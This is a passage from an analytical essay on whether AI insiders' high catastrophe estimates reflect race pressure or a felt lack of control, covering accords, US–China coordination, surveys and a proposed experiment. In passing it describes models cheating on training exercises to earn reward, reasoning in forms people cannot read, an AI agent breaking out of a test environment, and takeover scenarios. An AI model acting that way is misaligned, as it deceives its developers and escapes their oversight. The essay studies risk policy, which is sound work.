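Governments and companies have made some joint commitments, but none limits the speed of AI development. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. So far the commitments are voluntary, though *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning them into law. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter legislation later. The audits could still help a future agreement to slow down, because companies used to inspection could more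 easily prove that they had done so.

The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded the plan, which the White House announced after a Chinese state visit in September. A hotline could help each government learn about accidents and avoid mistaking them for attacks. But a government could report every incident promptly without limiting or slowing the research that led to it. The hotline is therefore better evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI at all than that they can slow its development.

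Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, can discourage the cooperation needed to pace AI development. An agreement between rivals to delay their products may look like an agreement to restrict output, which Felstead lists among the legal concerns, along with price fixing, dividing up a market and sharing sensitive information. He argues that the possibility of prosecution may deter companies from working together on safety, even if their fears are unfounded.

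Antitrust law is a real obstacle to cooperation, but it does not stop a company from slowing down by itself or from obeying a law that slows everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have an arrangement for sharing information. To allow more ambitious cooperation, Congress could create an exemption or regulators could issue guidance, which Anthropic requested in 2024. Insiders may be right that their companies cannot simply agree to slow down under present law, but the US government could change that law.

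Nobody used much collective control over AI development in 2026, but more may have been available. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace development, with little preparation. In an example with three frontier companies, it puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed. Regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These numbers are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, one government has more unused control than any company has achieved alone.

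### Whether someone else would build it

Insiders often defend their work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Anthropic has made this argument about itself, reasoning in a passage quoted by Lawfare that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. The strength of the argument depends on who stops and how long it would take to replace them.

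The argument that "someone else will build it" is strongest for a single employee, whom a company could probably replace within months. A frontier lab is harder to replace, because there are only a few. If one stopped, its rivals would probably still build similar models, and recent releases suggest that they are close behind. It is less certain that they would do so "nearly as fast", as Amodei put it in January, because the field would lose a large share of its talent and computing power, and the remaining companies would face one fewer competitor. In Gan's model of three racing labs, when one nearly stops, the others slow down too.

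The argument is weakest for the American companies as a group. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. An American halt would therefore slow China too.

Parrack argues that the lead in months understates the American advantage, since the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Suppose China has 1 unit and puts half of it into research. The United States could match that with 0.5 of its 9 units and have 8.5 left for other uses, 17 times what China would have left. Parrack also estimates that a leading American lab could do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally capable AI. If so, American companies could give up some of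 their lead to work on safety and still recover it.

This depends on keeping chips and secrets from China. Parrack says the American lead is an illusion if China can steal the most capable models overnight, and that frontier labs are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. Time spent on security could therefore lengthen the effective lead. China might also pool its computing power in one project while American companies keep theirs divided.

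With a lead of a year, the United States could slow down somewhat without handing the race to China. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal in making AI safe, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, the argument from replaceability applies again after the first year, unless the two governments have reached an agreement by then.

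### When doubt about slowing down keeps the race going

Believing that nobody can slow down can help make it true. In the stag hunt described earlier, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, each side does better to pause if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to pause. If both sides put that chance at 50%, both pause. If repeated claims that a slowdown is impossible lower their estimates to 40%, both race, even though the technology and the companies' interests haven't changed. Each side then takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

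In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the belief would accurately describe both sides' incentives, but those incentives can change. Karpf insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation can reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

The belief that AI is inevitable can also bring new companies into the race, as it helped to do with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. Anthropic's founders may have been right that AI was coming, but they also helped to bring it sooner, unless other companies would have made the same advances at the same time.

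Nobody has measured how much such beliefs have sped up the real race, but companies can make these beliefs easier to test. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log how it uses its computing power and publish the totals after an independent audit. Competitors could then check a company's claim that it is slowing down. A company could start publishing these figures before slowing down.

Beliefs about control also affect where people direct their efforts. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that pressing the labs to pace or pause without government help is one of the most promising ways to prevent a catastrophe in the next 6 to 12 months. Someone convinced that companies have no choice would not try it. The US government could likewise test its doubts about China. As the AI Futures Project points out, it could slow American development for a limited period, see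 whether China followed, and speed up again if China was about to overtake.

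## Whether low control explains the high estimates

Race pressure probably accounts for part of some high estimates, because people expect a race to leave too little time for safety work. Someone with no role in the race could draw the same inference. Premise 4 of the low-control explanation, that perceiving little control raises the estimates, is therefore plausible as an account of how some insiders reason, but nobody has tested whether feeling powerless raises their estimates further.

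### The evidential and psychological routes

Competition can raise an estimate because it is evidence about how much safety work developers will do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, gave several examples in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026:

- Some of the programming exercises that labs use in training are impossible to solve honestly, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Labs try to find and fix these exercises, but companies in a race have more urgent priorities.
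- Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can check. A design that reasons in a form nobody can read might be several times more efficient, and a lab that refused to use it would fall behind.
- Developers may need to stop and redo their training several times on the way to superintelligence, and the delays would add up.

People who find these examples convincing will think a race is more dangerous than a slowdown, regardless of how much influence they feel they have. Because their estimate rests on evidence, a retired engineer who has never worked on AI should reach the same one from the same facts.

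On the psychological route, a sense of powerlessness raises the estimate beyond what the evidence supports. It is hard to tell from people's statements which route led to their estimate. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected answers from 59 people before a summit in February 2026. One respondent wrote that competition "means we build superintelligence", and could not see how humans would retain control of something so much more capable. That answer could be a reasoned conclusion or an expression of despair.

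Suppose the hypothetical engineer and a colleague both give catastrophe a 16% chance, and both say they can do nothing about the race.

| | Engineer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the race continues | 75% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it continues | 20% | 28% |
| Chance of catastrophe if all the companies slow down | 4% | 4% |
| Total | 16% | 16% |

The colleague has the same evidence as the engineer about the danger of a race, but his sense of helplessness has raised his estimate of that danger from 20% to 28%. Without that increase, his total would be 12%. An interviewer who heard only the totals would see no difference between the two people. Even if the interviewer also heard the 28%, it would not prove that the colleague's feelings had affected his judgment, because he might know something alarming about an unreleased model.

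Amodei and one of his critics disagree about where high estimates come from. In his January essay, Amodei criticised "doomerism", which he defined as thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way as well as believing that doom is inevitable. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the frontier labs, replied that some people do exaggerate, but that it is also reasonable to think the risk is very high. Greenblatt is right that we cannot tell from the size of an estimate how someone arrived at it.

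### What each route predicts

If race pressure raises estimates, three comparisons should show it, and two of them could also help to separate the routes.

| Comparison | Evidential route | Psychological route |
|---|---|---|
| One person imagines a race, then a coordinated slowdown or a long lead | The estimate falls | The estimate falls, perhaps by more |
| Two colleagues know the same things but have different amounts of influence | They give the same estimate | The more influential one gives a lower estimate |
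| Companies or governments take a credible step towards coordination | The estimate falls as far as the step makes a slowdown more likely | The estimate may fall further, because people feel less helpless |

Conditional estimates, made on the assumption that a particular thing happens, are the most direct evidence about whether the race contributes to someone's total. They are much less useful for separating the routes, because a person who feels helpless may lower her estimate out of relief when asked to imagine a slowdown.

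### Estimates that fall without a race

Greenblatt put the overall chance of an AI takeover at about 40%, and at perhaps 20% if Anthropic led its rivals by three months, which he considered an optimistic case for the company. He thought the risk would be substantially lower if the company had a lead of two or three years and used it well.

Kokotajlo's estimates fall further. He thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under race conditions. His project's proposal, Plan A, is a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the two countries adopted it. The two estimates cover somewhat different harms, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

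Other people's estimates, including Christiano's, also depend on the race. PauseAI, a campaign group, publishes a list of catastrophe estimates that includes one of 40% from its founder, Joep Meindertsma. According to a note, the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so most of his hope for survival depends on collective control.

Greenblatt thinks the United States and China could verify and enforce a slowdown, for example by each destroying a large fraction of its computing power. He doesn't expect them to have the political will. His estimate is therefore high even though he thinks a good deal of collective control is available.

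These are only a few people, and most are not insiders. Greenblatt and Meindertsma don't work at frontier labs, and Kokotajlo no longer does. Kokotajlo and Meindertsma also advocate a slowdown, which gives them a reason to emphasise how much it would help. Still, their estimates show that someone can give a high total estimate mainly because they expect the race to continue.

Kokotajlo's group has also run about 100 role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten of them, the United States and China had already agreed informally to slow down, and those exercises went much better on average than the rest. The person playing the AI systems decides whether they are aligned, so the exercises mostly reflect what the participants expect and are not independent evidence of the danger.

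### Doubts about technical control

Some estimates would stay high even if the race ended. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. That claim is about technical control, and it would apply even to a single company with no competitors.

Kokotajlo said that people at MIRI, with whom he has discussed his plan, expect it to fail early because decision makers would approve AI designs that seemed aligned but were not. In that case, a slowdown would help only if it lasted until researchers had far better methods. An online commenter who had modelled a race between the United States and China put the chance of doom at about 60% overall and 45% without a race, so most of the risk remained even in this less extreme view.

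An older survey asked AI safety and strategy researchers about two causes of disaster. It went to about 117 people, and 44 replied, according to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. The first question asked how likely the future is to lose most of its potential value because humanity does too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same loss is because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports median answers of 20% and 30%, respectively.

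If respondents took the wording literally, they thought more research could prevent much of the danger, but not all of it. A race could increase the preventable part by leaving less time for research. Neither question mentioned competition, though, so the answers do not show how much respondents blamed it for the shortfall in research.

Race pressure should matter most to people who think alignment is difficult but solvable. Suppose three engineers agree that a race would leave one year for safety work and a slowdown would leave ten.

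- One thinks alignment will take three months. She gives a low estimate in either case.
- Another thinks it will take five years. Her estimate is high for a race and low for a slowdown.
- The last thinks it will take 30 years. She gives a high estimate in either case, unless the slowdown could be extended.

All three feel the same race pressure, but only the engineer who expects alignment to take five years gives a high estimate mainly because of that pressure. Real opinions vary in much the same way. Kokotajlo said that some people at AI companies think the problems aren't real, while others expect to solve them along the way or with a few months' delay. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research.

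This helps explain why some insiders under race pressure are not very alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed the July statement although he did not yet think the current pace was dangerous, and Musk expects humans to lose control of AI but still predicts abundance. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who is outside the labs, arguing that nuclear arms control is no model for stopping AI and describing himself as "about as far from an AI safetyist as it's possible to be". Low perceived control therefore leads to a high estimate only if the person also believes that uncontrolled AI would be dangerous.

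### People with more influence

If feeling little control makes people more worried, senior staff should be less worried than junior colleagues who know the same things. The available reports conflict. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more concerned about extinction, which contradicts the prediction. Greenblatt wrote that some members of Anthropic's alignment science team think the risk is much higher than Amodei's January essay implied. This fits the prediction, since Amodei, as chief executive, has more power over the company than they do.

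Neither report compares people with equal knowledge. Alignment scientists may know more than Amodei about how safety methods fail. Amodei also has to reassure customers and investors, while a researcher speaking to colleagues may not have to. Christiano gained influence over one company when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the 10% estimate he gave afterwards doesn't by itself show whether the new role changed his mind.

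It would be better to compare the same people's estimates before and after a promotion. If a researcher joined her company's leadership, learned nothing new about AI and lowered her estimate, a greater sense of control would be a likely reason. In practice she would almost certainly learn something that could also change her estimate, such as how seriously the other leaders take safety.

### Estimates after steps to coordinate

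Kokotajlo became more optimistic about how people would handle AI after the staff statement in July, as both routes predict.

Most steps should change a well-reasoned estimate only slightly. Plan A puts the chance that governments will adopt something like it at between 5% and 20%. If catastrophe has a 15% chance under the plan and a 50% chance otherwise, even raising the chance of adoption from 5% to 20% lowers the overall chance of catastrophe only from about 48% to 43%. Anthropic's six-week training delay, which forecasters expect to postpone dangerous capabilities by days, should have almost no effect on the estimate.

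Critics of Anthropic's steps reacted as the evidential route predicts. Lifland said the steps went in the right direction but not far enough. Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he had likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading the November essay he decided 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

Some forms of coordination could leave the danger high. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that computing power and banned software techniques would accumulate during a long pause. If one project secretly broke the agreement, it might reach superintelligence within a week, and fear of this could tempt others to break it first. In about two of Kokotajlo's exercises, governments limited computing power without making research transparent, and alignment research made little progress. In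 one of these, a new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Someone who thinks this outcome is likely has good reason not to lower her estimate when governments announce a pause.

Estimates from 2026 are also hard to compare because the evidence about AI changed at the same time. An insider whom the agreements made more hopeful about coordination could still have raised her total estimate if her alarm at the new models outweighed that hope.

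### Selection and reverse causation

Worried people may choose to work on AI safety, which would raise the average estimate among staff even if working at a lab had no effect on anyone's estimate. The summit survey illustrates how strong this selection can be. Its respondents' median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, and about three-quarters gave at least 14%. By comparison, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an AI Impacts survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%.

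The questions differed, but the summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample probably favoured people who were already concerned. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and then recommended essays promoting some of those views. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. People at a frontier lab could similarly hear high estimates from colleagues and come to treat them as normal.

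Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may refuse to work at a lab, and someone who becomes more alarmed may resign, as Jacob Coxon did. The people who remain would then give lower estimates than those who refused or resigned. In either case, selection explains who is in the group but not why an individual's estimate changes.

Even when the same person reports both high risk and low control, the high estimate may have caused the sense of powerlessness. An engineer who thinks AI is harmless may see competition as the ordinary way to get better products. If she comes to expect a catastrophe, the same competition will look like a trap, and she may start to notice how little she can do about it.

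Worry can also make people look for more control, as it may have done with Amodei. At the summit, respondents most often wanted significantly more resources for advocacy, policy and similar work on institutions. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14 options, chosen by 15%. Respondents may have thought technical research already had enough money, but their answers do not suggest that people with high estimates have given up on changing what companies and governments do.

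### How far to trust the estimates

Even if insiders are right that they have limited control, this affects how other people should use their estimates. For example, a minister deciding whether to support an agreement to slow AI down needs the hypothetical engineer's conditional estimates, 20% if the race continues and 4% if it ends. Her total of 16% includes her guess that governments probably won't act. That guess is partly about what the minister will do, so it should not affect the minister's decision.

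An insider's total estimate can also become outdated when politics changes. The introduction to Lawfare's interview about Plan A, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, mentions that Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries, but argues that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world. A total estimate made before such a change would be too high even if the insider's conditional estimates were still sound.

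If feeling powerless inflates estimates, the effect could be large enough to matter. In the studies of personal risk, correlations between perceived control and people's estimates of their own risk ranged from −0.14 to −0.33. The standard deviation of the summit estimates was 24 percentage points. If the same correlations held there, a person whose sense of control was one standard deviation below average would give an estimate about 3 to 8 points above average. This is only an illustration, since those studies concerned infections and other personal harms, and part of the difference could come from people correctly inferring a higher risk from their lack of control.

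Low control might instead make insiders more accurate. People who operate a technology may be too calm because they are used to fixing its faults. Insiders who don't expect to be able to fix a catastrophe lack this reassurance. Suppose that staff who feel in control put the chance of catastrophe at 8% on average, and those who feel powerless put it at 16%. Without knowing the correct figure, we can't tell whether the first group is too confident or the second too alarmed.

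Insiders' estimates can also fail to match how alarmed they feel. In *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, a safety researcher admits losing sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover is. The researcher's own estimate had once been much higher, and arguments with people who gave higher ones made 10–20% feel "pretty chill and low". A calm insider may therefore give a higher estimate than an alarmed one.

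### A survey and an experiment

A survey of lab employees could help to separate the routes if it asked for the parts of each estimate as well as the total. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of choosing the parts. They asked experts to build small networks of forecasting questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk. For race pressure, researchers could add these to the questions already proposed for lab employees:

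1. What is the chance that the leading companies will be under a verified limit on the speed of AI development by the end of 2028?
2. What would your catastrophe estimate be if they were, and if they were not?
3. What would it be if only one company could build advanced AI and it had ten years to make it safe?
4. How much could you personally change the outcome?

Question 3 removes competition, so a high answer would indicate doubt about technical control. The researchers could also check whether each person's direct estimate of the total matches the total implied by their answers to questions 1 and 2. If the engineer's answers implied 16%, but she gave 25% when asked directly, the extra 9 points might simply be a mistake. But if people who felt less control usually had larger excesses, that would be evidence for the psychological route. This check would miss any effect of feelings on the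 conditional estimates.

An experiment could detect that effect by varying participants' feeling of control separately from the evidence they read. Half the participants, chosen at random, would write about a time when they changed a decision at work, and the others about a time when they could not. Half of each group, again chosen at random, would then read accurate information about how countries could verify a slowdown, and the rest would read something unrelated.

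| Difference between groups | Evidential route | Psychological route |
|---|---|---|
| Those who wrote about failing to change a decision, compared with the others | Same estimates | Higher estimates, including for a continuing race |
| Those who read about verification, compared with the others | A slowdown looks more likely, so the total is lower, but the estimate for a continuing race is the same | The estimate for a continuing race is lower too |

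The experiment would need many more participants than earlier studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, the researchers would need about 370 people in each, if estimates varied as much as they did at the summit. For a 10-point difference, they would need about 92 in each. Participants might guess the purpose of the writing task, so the researchers should present it as a separate study.

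To test for selection and reverse causation, the researchers could survey new recruits before their first day and every year after that. If recruits already gave high estimates when they arrived, working at the lab could not have caused them. If perceived control usually fell before estimates rose, reverse causation would be less likely.

Researchers can't check extinction estimates against outcomes, but they could ask the same employees to forecast smaller events, such as whether another AI agent will break out of a test environment within a year. If employees who felt powerless predicted more incidents than happened, that would be some reason to lower their catastrophe estimates, and if those who felt in control predicted too few, that would be some reason to raise theirs. Any adjustment should be small, because skill at forecasting incidents may not carry over to forecasting extinction.
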